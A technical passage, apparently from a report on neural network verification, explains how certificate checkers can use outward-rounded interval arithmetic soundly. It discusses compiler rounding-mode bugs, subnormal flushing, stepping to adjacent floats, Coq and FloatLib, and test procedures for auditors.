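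A Farkas leaf requires a different change. Gokavarapu's checker tests whether coefficients cancel exactly, and an interval that contains 0 but also contains other numbers is not enough to show that they do. For example, suppose the coefficients are 2^24, 1, −2^24 and −1. In single precision, adding them from left to right with outward rounding gives the interval [−1, 1]. This contains the true sum, 0, but the checker cannot rule out a sum of 1, so it has to treat the interval as a leftover coefficient, as in Marabou's format. If the variable lies between −5 and 5, this adds 5 to the upper end of the total, which must still be low enough for a contradiction.

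Finally, the checker compares the upper end of the bound with the threshold, which it has rounded in the stricter direction if necessary. The code should accept if the bound is at most the threshold, instead of rejecting if the bound is greater, because the two tests differ when an overflow has produced "not a number". Both comparisons are then false, so the first test rejects the certificate and the second accepts it.

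### The small network again

With a = 0.333, the certificate for y = h1 − h2 supports y ≤ 0.334, but ordinary rounding to three digits could give a bound that is too low. With outward rounding, the calculation goes as follows.

| Step | Exact | Three-digit interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of the line above h1 | 1/3 | [0.333, 0.334] |
| Its intercept | 2/3 | [0.666, 0.667] |
| Bound on h1, coefficient of x | 0.5 | [0.499, 0.501] |
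| Bound on h1, constant | 0.5 | [0.499, 0.501] |
| Bound on h2, coefficient of x | 0.4995 | [0.499, 0.500] |
| Bound on h2, constant | 0.1665 | [0.166, 0.167] |
| Bound on y, coefficient of x | 0.0005 | [−0.001, 0.002] |
| Bound on y, constant | 0.3335 | [0.332, 0.335] |

Since x lies between −1 and 1, the term in x adds at most 0.002, and the checker computes the bound y ≤ 0.335 + 0.002 = 0.337. It accepts the claim y ≤ 0.34 and rejects y ≤ 1/3.

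An exact checker would also reject y ≤ 1/3 here, because with a = 0.333 the certificate proves only y ≤ 0.334. The certificate also proves y ≤ 0.335, but the interval checker falsely rejects it. If the programmer computes the intercept as twice the slope, its interval becomes [0.666, 0.668] and the final bound becomes 0.338. This version rejects slightly more claims, but both programs are sound. Correct outward rounding can cause false rejections but never a false acceptance, so an auditor who has confirmed that every operation rounds outward doesn't need to check which order of steps the programmer chose.

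More digits make false rejections rarer. In double precision, the same steps give a bound within 10^-15 of 0.334. But no binary precision is enough to verify the claim y ≤ 1/3, which an exact checker accepts with a = 1/3. The upper end of the interval must be at least 1/3, and no binary floating-point number equals 1/3, so the upper end always exceeds it.

The short slopes from the previous section also help here. With a slope of 0.34 in both lines, every product and sum fits in three digits, so the intervals have zero width.

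### Width from repeated variables

Hickey and colleagues identify repeated variables as the main cause of wide intervals, and rounding usually contributes less. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could take a different value, so if x lies in [−1, 1], x − x evaluates to [−2, 2] instead of 0.

In the small network, h1 lies between 0 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives y ≤ 1, although y never exceeds 0. None of these steps involves rounding. The bound is too high because it combines the largest h1, at x = 1, with the smallest h2, at x ≤ −1/3.

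The two lines reduce the bound to 1/3 because they describe both neurons in terms of the same x, and most of the x terms cancel. They cancel only if the checker subtracts the coefficients before it substitutes the range of x. If it bounds each line separately, it gets at most 1 for h1 and at least −1/3 for h2, so y ≤ 4/3, which is worse than using no lines. An exact checker that used this order would also get 4/3, so exact arithmetic doesn't remove this kind of width.

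In *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, Szász and Bánhelyi (2024) measured the effect with methods designed to control rounding errors. They compared plain intervals with symbolic propagation, which writes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs and adds a new variable for each ReLU that may be on or off. The table gives average output widths for input intervals of width 0.02.

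| Network (normal training) | Plain intervals | Symbolic propagation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 layers of 50 | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 9.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 |
| 6 layers of 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 |

For the widest network, plain intervals were about 900 times wider, while symbolic propagation took only 0.092 seconds on a processor instead of 0.058.

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, uses a similar representation called a zonotope, in which each neuron's value is a constant plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with two outputs, y0 = 3e + 2f − 2 and y1 = e + 2f. Bounded separately, y0 lies between −7 and 3 and y1 between −3 and 3. These bounds do not prove y0 ≤ y1, but the difference y0 − y1 is 2e − 2, which is never positive. A checker for a classification property should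 therefore bound the difference between two scores instead of each score separately.

### Width from rounding

In double precision, a directed rounding changes a result by less than 2^-52 of its size, or about 2.2 × 10^-16. These errors add up as they do in the deployed network, so in a dot product with 1,000 terms and a bias, each end of the interval is off by at most about 2.2 × 10^-13 times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. If that sum is 100, each end is off by at most about 2.2 × 10^-11. If the certificate's bound clears the threshold by 0.01, that margin is about 450 million times the error from this dot product.

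In single precision, the same calculation gives an error of 0.012, which is already larger than the margin. Later layers can magnify both errors. If seven more layers each multiply them by ten, the double-precision error becomes 0.0002 and the single-precision error becomes 120,000.

GPUPoly is the part of the ERAN verifier that computes linear relaxations on a graphics processor. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) replaced every coefficient with an interval and rounded its endpoints outward. This doubled the memory and more than doubled the number of operations, and they could not use standard matrix libraries. GPUPoly still proved robustness for a 34-layer network with nearly a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds.

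GPUPoly rounds its intervals outward to cover errors in its own calculation. It also widens the interval for every product, moving both ends to the next representable number, to cover rounding in the deployed network. Murray separated the two effects on the full test sets of five image networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that GPUPoly verified and found correctly classified.

| Network | Double-precision analysis | Double-precision analysis, charge for a float32 network | Single-precision analysis and network |
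| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

In the first column, GPUPoly widens its bounds to allow for rounding error in a network that runs in double precision. When Murray removed this allowance and kept only GPUPoly's own outward rounding, the verdict stayed the same for every image. He takes this result as the most that the relaxation could prove in real arithmetic. Confirming that would take an exact run, but GPUPoly's own rounding is about as small as the allowance, so it probably didn't change any verdicts either.

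The losses from the first column to the second come entirely from allowing for rounding error in the deployed network, because the analysis still runs in double precision. They would be larger if Murray had also fully accounted for rounding in the network's additions.

In the last column, the analysis itself runs in single precision and proves almost nothing on four of the five networks. Murray attributes this to the analysis's own rounding errors, which compound as it substitutes one layer into the next. These errors do not explain all of the extra loss, because the allowance for rounding error in each product is also up to twice as large, and GPUPoly now also accounts for rounding in the additions at float32 precision. A checker for float32 networks should still do its own arithmetic in double precision.

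If the certificate is about the real-valued network, the checker can leave out the allowance for the network's rounding error, and the first column suggests that outward rounding then loses little or nothing. For the deployed network, the loss depends on where the checker adds the allowance. GPUPoly adds it to every product in the backward substitution, where it compounds. Murray's certifier adds a single error term to the gap between two scores. Helped by double-precision measurements of each network, it kept at least 98.3% of its real-arithmetic result on four of the networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly kept 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70% on the others. A relaxation checker could add the allowance once per neuron, using the error formula for dot products, but Murray's comparison doesn't include such a checker.

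### PyRAT and constraint solvers

PyRAT also rounds outward, but only on a CPU. Lemesle and colleagues explain that on a GPU it cannot change the rounding mode and loses its guarantee for real arithmetic. Users can also turn the guarantee off to save time. An auditor therefore has to know whether PyRAT ran on a CPU or a GPU, and whether the guarantee was on. PyRAT's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) mentions both floating-point soundness and fast GPU computation, and a reader could easily assume that one run provides both.

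Interval-based constraint solvers such as IBEX and RealPaver have long used outward rounding, and a checker could also use their technique of passing information backwards as well as forwards. Given x = y + z, for example, a solver keeps only the values of x in the range of y + z, then the values of y in the range of x − z, and the values of z in the range of x − y. It discards only values that no solution can have, so an empty interval means there is no solution.

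On the small network, this proves y < 0.1 without splitting or lines. A counterexample needs y ≥ 0.1.

- Since h1 = y + h2 and h2 is at least 0, h1 is at least 0.1. The first neuron is therefore on, and z1 is at least 0.1.
- Since h2 = h1 − y and h1 is at most 1, h2 is at most 0.9, and so is z2.
- From z1 = 1.5x − 0.5, x is at least 0.6/1.5 = 0.4.
- From z2 = 1.5x + 0.5, x is at most 0.4/1.5, which rounds up to 0.267 with three digits.

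No x satisfies both conditions, and the gap between 0.267 and 0.4 is far larger than any rounding error. The relaxation alone could only prove y ≤ 1/3.

*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, by Tsao and Talbot, presents JET, a solver of this kind that rounds outward on graphics processors too. When propagation isn't enough, JET splits the input region into smaller boxes. A certificate could list these boxes, and a checker could repeat the propagation in each one.

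They tested JET and four other verifiers on nine small problems, with a five-minute limit for each, and switched off the verifiers' separate searches for counterexamples. JET gave no wrong answers, but it proved no properties and solved only two problems, both by finding a counterexample. PyRAT solved one problem in its sound mode. On a graphics processor, it gave three answers, but two were wrong because it reported UNSAT for problems that have counterexamples.

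Tsao and Talbot attribute PyRAT's slowness in sound mode to the time it spends switching rounding modes. That may explain the difference on the three smallest problems, but both versions ran out of time on the other six. The wrong answers are what one would expect from rounding errors, although they were not traced to a particular operation. Nine problems are too few to show much about how fast interval arithmetic could be in a checker, which doesn't have to search for a proof.

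### Exponentials and sigmoids

Even an exact checker has to enclose exponentials and sigmoids between two numbers, whereas an interval checker already works with such pairs. Daumas and colleagues get bounds on the exponential from the series

e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 + …

For x between −1 and 0, the terms of the Taylor series for e^x alternate in sign and shrink, so stopping after a positive term gives an upper bound and stopping after a negative term gives a lower bound. At x = −1/2, stopping after the x⁴ term gives 0.60678 (rounded up), and adding one more term gives 0.60651 (rounded down). For x below −1, the method divides x by a whole number k to bring it into this range, bounds the exponential there, and raises the result to the power k. For positive x, it uses e^x = 1/e^(−x), which swaps the upper and lower bounds.

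Computing the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then takes only one addition and one division. At x = 1/2, the bounds above put it between 0.62236 and 0.62247. Because the sigmoid is increasing, its values over an interval lie between the lower bound at the left endpoint and the upper bound at the right endpoint.

The choice of formula matters because repeated variables can widen the computed interval. The sigmoid also equals e^x/(1 + e^x), which contains e^x twice. For x between 0 and 1, this version gives about 0.27 to 1.36, although the sigmoid never reaches 1. The version with a single exponential gives the true range, about 0.50 to 0.73.

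An interval exponential needs its own proved error bound, covering both the rounding and the error of the approximating polynomial. Calling the standard exponential function with the rounding mode set to "up" does not guarantee an upper bound. In *Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa*, de Dinechin, Lauter and Melquiond (2018) explain that the original IEEE 754 standard specified rounding for the four basic operations and the square root, but not for exponentials or logarithms. The square root in batch normalisation is therefore as easy to enclose as a quotient. They found the written proofs for one optimised library extremely error-prone, with several pages of proof for a few lines of code. For a checker, a short series evaluated in interval arithmetic may be slower but is much easier to audit.

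A checker can also use intervals to verify a linear relaxation of the sigmoid, for which testing the end points isn't enough. Suppose the certificate claims that the line 0.12x + 0.65 lies above the sigmoid for x from −4 to 4. The checker divides the range into 128 pieces of width 1/16. Both the line and the sigmoid rise, so on each piece it compares the line's lowest value, at the left end, with an upper bound on the sigmoid's highest value, at the right end. If the line's value is at least as high in every comparison, the relaxation is valid on the whole range.

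The line comes closest to the curve near x = 1.82, where it is about 0.0078 higher. Comparing opposite ends of a piece uses up 0.12/16 = 0.0075 of that gap, so the test passes if the sigmoid's upper bound is at most 0.0003 too high. A line with half the gap would need about twice as many pieces. A line that touches the curve between the end points would normally fail no matter how many pieces the checker used, so the verifier has to raise such a line slightly before writing it into the certificate.

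## Getting directed rounding right in a real program

The containment theorem depends on the machine rounding each result in the right direction. Processors can do this for the basic operations, but most use the same instruction for every rounding direction and choose the direction from a status flag, as Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2019) explain in *Primitive Floats in Coq*. The flag's setting applies to all later operations until the program changes it.

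On x86 processors, two bits in a control register named MXCSR hold the rounding mode, which C programs set by calling fesetround. The expression x + y looks the same in the source code whichever way it rounds, so an auditor has to work out which rounding mode was set when the addition ran. Compilers often move additions, so the auditor also has to check that the compiler left this one where the programmer put it.

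### When the compiler ignores the mode

*Optimization generates incorrect code with -frounding-math option* (2008), a bug report for the C compiler GCC, describes an error in compiling a straightforward function for interval division. The function sets the rounding mode to down and computes x/y for the lower end, then sets the mode to up and computes x/y again for the upper end. The compiler treats the second division as a repetition of the first and removes it, so both ends hold the quotient rounded down.

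A later comment gives the example of dividing 1 by the double nearest to 0.2. That double is slightly more than 0.2, so the exact quotient is about 2.8 × 10^-16 below 5, and the upper end of the interval should be 5. GCC 8.3 with full optimisation returned 4.999999999999999, which is about 6 × 10^-16 below the exact quotient, so a checker that relied on it could wrongly accept a certificate. The symptom is a zero-width interval for a number that has no exact floating-point representation.

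The option in the report's title doesn't prevent this, because it stops GCC from assuming that the mode is "to nearest" but not from assuming that the mode is the same everywhere. The C standard's FENV_ACCESS directive lets a programmer declare that the mode may change, but GCC's manual page *Floating Point* lists it as not implemented. The C++ committee, WG21, makes support for it optional. Intel's compiler gave the right answers in the same test, but according to Intel's *Developer Guide and Reference*, access to the mode is off by default, and changing the mode never affects values already computed at compile time.

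Seemingly irrelevant details can determine whether the fault appears. Bagnara, a developer of the Parma Polyhedra Library, ran a test whose two bounds should have been 123,456,784 and 123,456,792, which are neighbours in single precision. They came out equal when GCC inlined the function (copied its code into the caller) and correct when an option prevented inlining. Koenig (2023), in *IEEE_SET_ROUNDING_MODE ineffective with common subexpression elimination*, reported the same problem in Fortran. One version of the test adds 0.1 and 0.2 in four rounding modes. Without optimisation the results differ as they should, but with optimisation all four are 0.30000000000000004, so a programmer who tests only the unoptimised build may never see the fault. A version that did the additions in a loop happened to work. In C, however, GCC can move an addition out of such a loop, according to *Floating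 point calculation moved out of loop despite fesetround* (2023).

The error can also affect code that never changes the mode. A program in the GCC report sets the variables b and c to 2^-200, computes 1 − b, switches to rounding down, and computes 1 − c. The mode then stays the same, and the program confirms that b equals c. Yet 1 − c prints as 1 − 2^-53, while 1 − b prints as 1 because the compiler reused the value computed before the switch.

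The usual workaround is a barrier, an empty piece of assembly code that the compiler has to treat as if it might change a variable. The commenters concluded that a programmer has to put barriers around the inputs and the result of each operation, and mark the barriers "volatile" so that the compiler doesn't move them. This works, but in a program with hundreds of operations, a missing barrier is easy to overlook.

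LLVM's *[IR] LangRef* (2024) specifies that LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and Rust, assumes rounding to nearest. Running the code in any other mode can lead to undefined behaviour, for which the compiler guarantees nothing. Special versions of the operations, called constrained intrinsics, carry a hint about the expected rounding mode. According to Cranmer (2024), in *Floating Point in LLVM*, these intrinsics disable most optimisations by default, and a function can't mix them with ordinary floating-point instructions.

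Rust passes this restriction on to the programmer. The documentation of `_mm_setcsr`, a Rust function that writes to the control register, warns that changing the rounding mode is immediately undefined behaviour. This applies even if the program restores the old mode before doing any arithmetic, because the compiler may move earlier or later operations between the two changes. A Rust checker that needs a different mode has to set it, do the arithmetic and restore the old mode inside a single block of assembly code. D gives programs access to the mode, but the Dlang documentation recommends changing it only at the start of a function and preventing the compiler from inlining that function.

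### Other code that uses the same register

Even if the compiler keeps every operation in its place, the rounding mode can still be wrong because each thread has its own copy of the register that stores it. If a checker starts a pool of worker threads and then sets the main thread to round up, the workers continue to round to nearest. The symptom is a bound that changes with the number of threads or is correct only when the program uses one thread.

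A library function can also change the rounding mode and fail to restore it, which makes intervals computed after the call unreliable. Library authors who restore the mode carefully still depend on the compiler. Sourceware's *math*, a patch discussion for the GNU C library, concerns a sum that the compiler reused across a mode change in the library's own code. The developers knew of no simple way to mark the function that sets the mode as a barrier, because compilers may keep values in registers across a function call.

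Mathematical functions have a further problem. In upward mode, an exponential gives no guaranteed upper bound and can also be less accurate than usual, as the design of a modern one shows. Faissole, Geneau de Lamarlière and Melquiond (2024), in *End-To-End Formal Verification of a Fast and Accurate Floating-Point Approximation*, write x as k·(ln 2)/64 + t, with k an integer and t small, and approximate e^t by a polynomial. To find k, the code divides x by (ln 2)/64, adds 1.5 × 2^52, and then subtracts it. Doubles of that size are 1 apart, so the addition rounds to an integer.

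When the mode is "to nearest", t is at most about 0.0054 in absolute value, and the proof of the polynomial's accuracy covers exactly this range. If a caller had set the mode to "up", k would be the next integer above and t could be twice as large, so the polynomial's error bound would no longer apply. Faissole and colleagues avoid this by running the function in the default mode and widening the result at the end.

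Their code also shows why a checker must not be compiled with -ffast-math, which lets the compiler rearrange floating-point formulas by the rules of ordinary algebra. Under those rules, adding and then subtracting 1.5 × 2^52 does nothing, but if the compiler removed the two steps, the function would no longer even roughly approximate the exponential. A build file may turn the option on without naming it. GCC's manual page *Options That Control Optimization* notes that -Ofast, which looks like a stronger version of the usual -O3, includes it.

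### Flushed numbers and failed comparisons

Nonzero doubles smaller than 2^-1022 in absolute value are called subnormal, and they have fewer significant digits the closer they are to zero. Processors can be slow at calculating with them, so the control register has settings that replace subnormal results or inputs with zero. In an interval checker, this can round a bound in the wrong direction. For example, the product of 2^-600 and 2^-430 is 2^-1030, but if subnormal results are replaced with zero, the upper end becomes 0, which is below the exact value.

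When subnormal numbers are flushed to zero, a product of positive numbers can get an interval whose upper end is exactly 0. Murray found that TensorFlow turns on flushing in single precision, so a checker that runs such a library in the same thread should confirm that flushing is off. Reading the compiler's output isn't always enough, since Cranmer reports that LLVM front ends don't consistently record the setting correctly.

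For ordinary networks this hardly matters in double precision. The smallest positive float32 weight is 2^-149, so a product needs at least seven such weights to fall below 2^-1022. But an attacker who controls the network file can include that many tiny weights, and can multiply the result by very large weights in later layers.

Overflow causes a different failure. If the upper end of a neuron's range becomes infinite and the next weight is 0, the product is "not a number" (NaN). A correctly written final comparison rejects a NaN, but a ReLU may replace it with 0 before then. A programmer might write ReLU as "if z > 0, return z, otherwise return 0". For z = NaN the comparison is false, so the function returns 0 as the upper end, even though the true upper end is unknown. The C call fmax(z, 0) also returns 0, because fmax ignores a NaN if its other argument is a number. The checker therefore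 has to test for NaN and infinity before each ReLU, but -ffast-math can remove these tests because it lets the compiler assume that neither occurs.

Formal proofs can contain a similar trap. In FloatLib, a floating-point library for Lean, the function that converts a floating-point number to a real number returns 0 for infinities and NaN. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) therefore states explicitly in each theorem that uses this function that the numbers must be finite.

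### Stepping to the adjacent number

A checker can avoid switching rounding modes by computing each endpoint in the default round-to-nearest mode, then moving a lower endpoint down to the next representable number and an upper endpoint up to the next one. This is sound because the exact result of an operation lies between the two representable neighbors of the rounded result.

Rounding t to nearest gives a number n, which is t itself if t is representable, and otherwise either ↓(t) or ↑(t), the representable numbers on either side of t. If n is t or ↑(t), it is already an upper bound, so the next number up is too. Otherwise n is ↓(t), and the next number up is ↑(t), because no representable number lies between them. The upper end is therefore at least t in every case, and the same argument with the directions reversed shows that the lower end is at most t.

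Overflow leaves the interval valid. Let M be the largest finite double, about 1.8 × 10^308. If t is far enough above M to round to infinity, the next number down is M, and the interval from M to infinity contains t. If t is only slightly above M, it rounds to M, and the next number up is infinity, so the interval still contains t. The simplest way to keep infinite ends from producing NaN later is to reject the certificate whenever an end is infinite. This can cause false rejections only for networks with extremely large values.

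The proof doesn't require n to be the nearer of the two neighbours, so it also holds if a library has left the rounding mode set to up, down or toward zero. It still holds if the compiler merges two identical operations, because both ends of the interval can start from the same n. But flushing subnormal results to zero breaks the proof. If t is 2^-1030 and the processor returns 0, the next number up is 2^-1074, which is still below t. An auditor therefore has to rule out flushing and -ffast-math, but not every change of rounding mode.

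Stepping gives wider intervals than directed rounding. Directed rounding turns an inexact result into an interval between two neighbouring numbers and an exact result into an interval of width zero, while stepping normally gives an interval two gaps wide in both cases. In the small network with y = h1 − h2, the short slope 0.34 made every step exact, so the checker proved y ≤ 0.34 with three-digit directed rounding. With stepping, the last subtraction alone raises the bound to 0.341, and the checker falsely rejects the claim. In double precision the extra width is around 10^-16 per operation, which matters only for properties with almost no margin.

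### Other ways to avoid the switch

Bertholon and colleagues describe a common trick that sets the mode to up once and leaves it there. The lower end comes from negating an upward-rounded result:

↓(x + y) = −↑((−x) + (−y))

With three decimal digits, the exact sum of 1.00 and 0.004 is 1.004. Rounding −1.004 up gives −1.00, and negating this gives 1.00, which is the sum rounded down. Changing a sign is always exact in floating point, so rounding down this way adds no extra error. It also avoids switching rounding modes, which is slow because the processor has to empty its instruction pipeline.

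The checker still depends on the register and the compiler. A compiler that assumes rounding to nearest may simplify the right-hand side to x + y, since the two are equal in that mode. In upward mode, the simplified version rounds the lower end up. Storing each lower end with its sign already reversed leaves fewer negations for a compiler to cancel.

Some processors have instructions that specify their own rounding direction. A thread on LLVM's mailing list, *Should rint and nearbyint be always constrained?*, mentions that recent x86 instructions can do this with the EVEX prefix. NVIDIA's graphics processors have no mode register, and CUDA, the language for programming them, provides separate functions such as \_\_dadd\_ru for addition rounded up and \_\_dadd\_rd for addition rounded down. Because these are different functions, the compiler should not confuse them, and an auditor can see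 the direction in the source code. Standard matrix libraries don't offer a choice of rounding direction, so the programmer has to write the matrix products by hand, as GPUPoly's developers did.

The remaining option is to do floating-point arithmetic in software, with integer instructions. The caller then passes the rounding direction as an argument to each operation, so there is no hidden state. libm, a math library for Rust, uses this design because Rust doesn't support the floating-point environment, according to a comment in its *env.rs*. MPFR, a C library for arithmetic with any chosen number of digits, works the same way. In *Certification of bounds on expressions involving rounded operators*, Daumas and Melquiond used MPFR for Gappa, a program that computes bounds with intervals. Gappa writes a proof of each bound for a proof assistant to check, so its own arithmetic doesn't have to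 be trusted.

### Hardware floating point in the Coq prover

Coq, now called Rocq, is a proof assistant that can run calculations as part of a proof. For a long time it emulated floating-point numbers with integers. Bertholon and colleagues report that this made calculations about a thousand times slower than an equivalent program in OCaml, the language Coq is written in. In 2019 they gave Coq access to the processor's double-precision operations. They left the rounding mode at "to nearest" because they considered switching modes slow and potentially unsound, and added functions that return the next floating-point number above or below a given one.

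CoqInterval, a library that proves bounds on real-valued formulas, needed rewriting to use them. Its proofs originally relied on every operation returning the correctly rounded result for the requested direction, which stepping doesn't provide. The developers replaced this requirement with a weaker one. *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for addition, which says that if neither upper end is minus infinity, the computed sum isn't minus infinity and is at least the exact sum. Containment was enough for all the interval proofs built on top. The change added about 9,700 lines to the library and removed 4,300.

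*Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) reports that interval proofs ran at least ten times faster with hardware floating-point numbers than with emulated ones. In Coq's virtual machine, individual additions ran 148 times faster and multiplications 243 times faster. Of 101 example proofs, 4 failed because stepping each bound outward to the next floating-point number lost too much precision. With emulated numbers of only 30 bits, the library's previous default, 14 failed. These examples suggest that an interval checker would lose few certificates by stepping, although a network's long sums may behave differently from the formulas in this collection.

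Faissole and colleagues later gained another factor of 20 in speed with their exponential. The older version summed an alternating series in interval arithmetic, as in the sigmoid example, so its correctness followed almost directly from the containment theorem. The newer one required a proof that the polynomial's approximation and rounding errors total at most 11 × 2^-62. An ordinary interval calculation could bound this error only by about 10^-2, because it bounds the polynomial and the exponential separately even though they are almost equal. A checker that evaluates few exponentials has little reason to take on such a proof.

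Using hardware arithmetic adds axioms, which are statements that Coq accepts without proof. Three axioms connect the processor's numbers to a mathematical description of them, and for each of fifteen operations, an axiom states that the hardware result matches a definition in Coq. The definitions take 398 lines, most of them from Flocq, an established library about floating-point arithmetic. Coq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so an auditor can at least see when a proof relies on the hardware.

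A false axiom may allow Coq to prove a false statement. In 2019, Bertholon and colleagues named a mismatch between the definitions and the hardware as one of the main risks. They also noted that different processors may return different bit patterns for NaN, and avoided contradictory results by treating all NaNs as equal. By 2023, developers had found and fixed three bugs. The definition of the "less than or equal" comparison was wrong, the definition of a function that classifies numbers had the sign reversed, and Coq's arrays conflicted with the way OCaml stores floating-point numbers. No proof could have exposed the first two bugs, because the proofs started from those definitions.

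### FloatLib's software arithmetic

FloatLib, released in September 2026, does its arithmetic in software. Its definitions follow the rules of IEEE 754, and Lean has checked a proof that each fast routine returns exactly the result its definition prescribes, including for infinities and NaN. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar also proved that directed addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root give outward bounds on the exact result. Infinity counts as a valid endpoint after an overflow, as with stepping. FloatLib returns warnings about overflow or inexact results as data along with the result, not as flags in a processor register.

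Proofs don't catch errors in the definitions they rely on, so the developers checked the definitions against TestFloat, a standard test program for floating-point arithmetic. They ran 102,454,320 cases in four rounding directions and found no difference. Almost 96% of the cases test the fused multiply-add, which computes xy + z with a single rounding, leaving about 4.3 million for all other operations. The tests ran on the definitions and not on every fast routine, but the proofs connect the routines to the definitions. A similar test would probably have exposed both bugs in Coq's comparison and classification functions.

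An auditor still has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime system when the checker runs as a compiled program. FloatLib can also optionally use the processor's own floating point. The proofs don't cover this option, so its name includes the word "Unchecked", and it is worth searching the checker's source code for that word.

FloatLib's main disadvantage is speed. In the published measurements, adding two doubles took 313 nanoseconds and dividing them took 1,447. Single-precision addition took 139 nanoseconds, compared with 34 for MPFR. If directed rounding takes about as long as rounding to nearest, the additions for both ends of a layer with 256 inputs and 256 neurons take about 0.04 seconds. That is acceptable for bounding a small network once, but a checker must repeat the calculation for every leaf or input piece in a certificate, and there can be thousands. George, Cruden and colleagues'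 Lean checker, which used ordinary double precision, could use FloatLib to add directed rounding for small networks.

### A test procedure for auditors

Most checkers will use the hardware without any such proofs, so an auditor has to test the rounding. Tests that the checker runs each time it starts are a good first step. Coq similarly refuses to run if a start-up test shows that the compiler has produced incorrect floating-point code.

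Dividing 1 by 3 in both directions should give two neighbouring doubles. Rounding to nearest gives the lower of the two, so this test shows whether rounding up works but not whether rounding down does. For 1/10, the nearest double is above the exact value, so that division tests the other direction. The program has to read the operands from outside, or the compiler may do the divisions itself before the program ever runs. Similar tests cover the other operations:

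- 1 + 2^-60 should give 1 rounded down and 1 + 2^-52 rounded up
- 2^-600 × 2^-430 should give 2^-1030, not 0
- 2^-1030 × 2^30 should give 2^-1000, which confirms that the processor doesn't flush inputs either
- a certificate that forces an overflow should be rejected

A checker that steps to adjacent numbers should contain the exact value in the first test and in both divisions, but its intervals will be wider.

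These tests are quick, but they examine only one place in the program at one moment. The compiler may handle an operation correctly in the test and wrongly in the dot product, just as it treated Koenig's additions differently inside and outside a loop. The test should therefore call the same compiled routines as the real calculation. The checker should also run it in every worker thread, and again before printing an acceptance, in case a library has changed the register. Even then, the tests can't detect a library that changes the mode and restores it before the final test.

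Next, the auditor reads the machine code, looking for missing operations, operations on the wrong side of a mode switch, and constants the compiler computed in advance. In the GCC report, the user found the fault by noticing one division instruction where the source had two divisions. This check is practical only if the arithmetic sits in a few short functions that the compiler is forbidden to inline. The result applies only to the build inspected, since a new compiler version or a changed option can produce different code. Reading the code also doesn't show what the register contains at run time, or what other libraries do to it.

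The third method checks operations on random operands against exact fractions. A short script in a language with built-in fractions can compute the exact sum, product or quotient and confirm that it lies in the checker's interval. If an operation that should round up rounds to nearest instead, its result is too low in about half of inexact cases, so 20 random tests with inexact results miss the fault only about once in a million attempts. The operands should differ widely in size and include zeros, subnormal numbers and values near the overflow limit, because uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 practically never reach these cases.

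Random tests are much worse at finding faults that affect only a few inputs. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar compared FloatLib with SoftPosit, a library for posits, another number format. In nearly 33 million evaluations, their results differed for only seven distinct inputs. One cause was a rounding step that overwrote the record of dropped digits, which matters only when the exact result is extremely close to a tie.

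The operations need their own tests, because a test on a whole certificate can miss incorrect rounding. Suppose the small network uses the double nearest to 1/3 as the slope a, and the program rounds every step to nearest, with ties to even. Four of the steps end in a tie or depend on one, yet the program reports y ≤ 6,004,799,503,160,662/2^54, exactly the bound that the certificate supports. A checker that never rounds outward would therefore pass this test.

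## Using fast floating point with a small exact check

A checker can use floating point for some of its arithmetic and exact fractions for the rest. It spends most of its time on long runs of multiplications and additions, which suit the processor's floating point. Few of the steps that turn the results into a verdict need much computation, so the checker can do those in fractions. Where the designer divides the work determines how much time this saves and how a wrong floating-point result can affect the verdict.

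### A rounded matrix product with an exact error bound

Murray's certifier for float32 networks needs an upper bound on the operator norm of every weight matrix. The exact certifier by Tobler and colleagues needs the same bounds and took 19 hours to compute them for CIFAR-10. The Frobenius norm is much quicker to compute, but on these networks such simple bounds are 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer. These factors multiply across the layers to between 10^4 and 10^10, so the certifier would accept nothing. Murray therefore kept the repeated squaring, in which the certifier repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, but changed the arithmetic.

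Multiplying an n × n matrix by its transpose takes about n³ multiplications, while dividing every entry by some number takes only n² divisions. Murray does the n³ part in ordinary double precision, without controlling the rounding direction, and most of the rest in fractions. The fractions include a bound on how far the rounded product P can be from the true product AᵀA. If A has p rows and q columns and every entry of P is finite, then

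‖P − AᵀA‖ ≤ γ·F² + (1 + γ′)·p·q·t

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, F is an upper bound on ‖A‖, γ is (1 + 2^-53)^p − 1, γ′ is the same with p − 1 in place of p, and t is 2^-1075. The last term is almost always negligible.

The lemma follows from the error bound for dot products that Murray also uses to bound the network's own rounding error. Each entry of P is a dot product of two columns of A, so apart from the negligible term, its error is at most γ times the product of the two columns' lengths. Squaring these bounds, adding them over all pairs of columns and taking the square root gives γ·F².

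A matrix with the single column (1.01, 0.333) shows why the correction is necessary. Its norm is the length of the column, √1.130989, or about 1.0635. With three decimal digits, the squares round to 1.02 and 0.111 and their sum to 1.13, which gives a norm of about 1.0630. This is below the true norm, so a certifier that used it could accept a false claim. At this precision γ is about 0.01, and 1.142 is a valid value for F², so the lemma adds 0.0115 to the computed sum of 1.13. The corrected norm is √1.1415, or about 1.0684, which is above the true norm.

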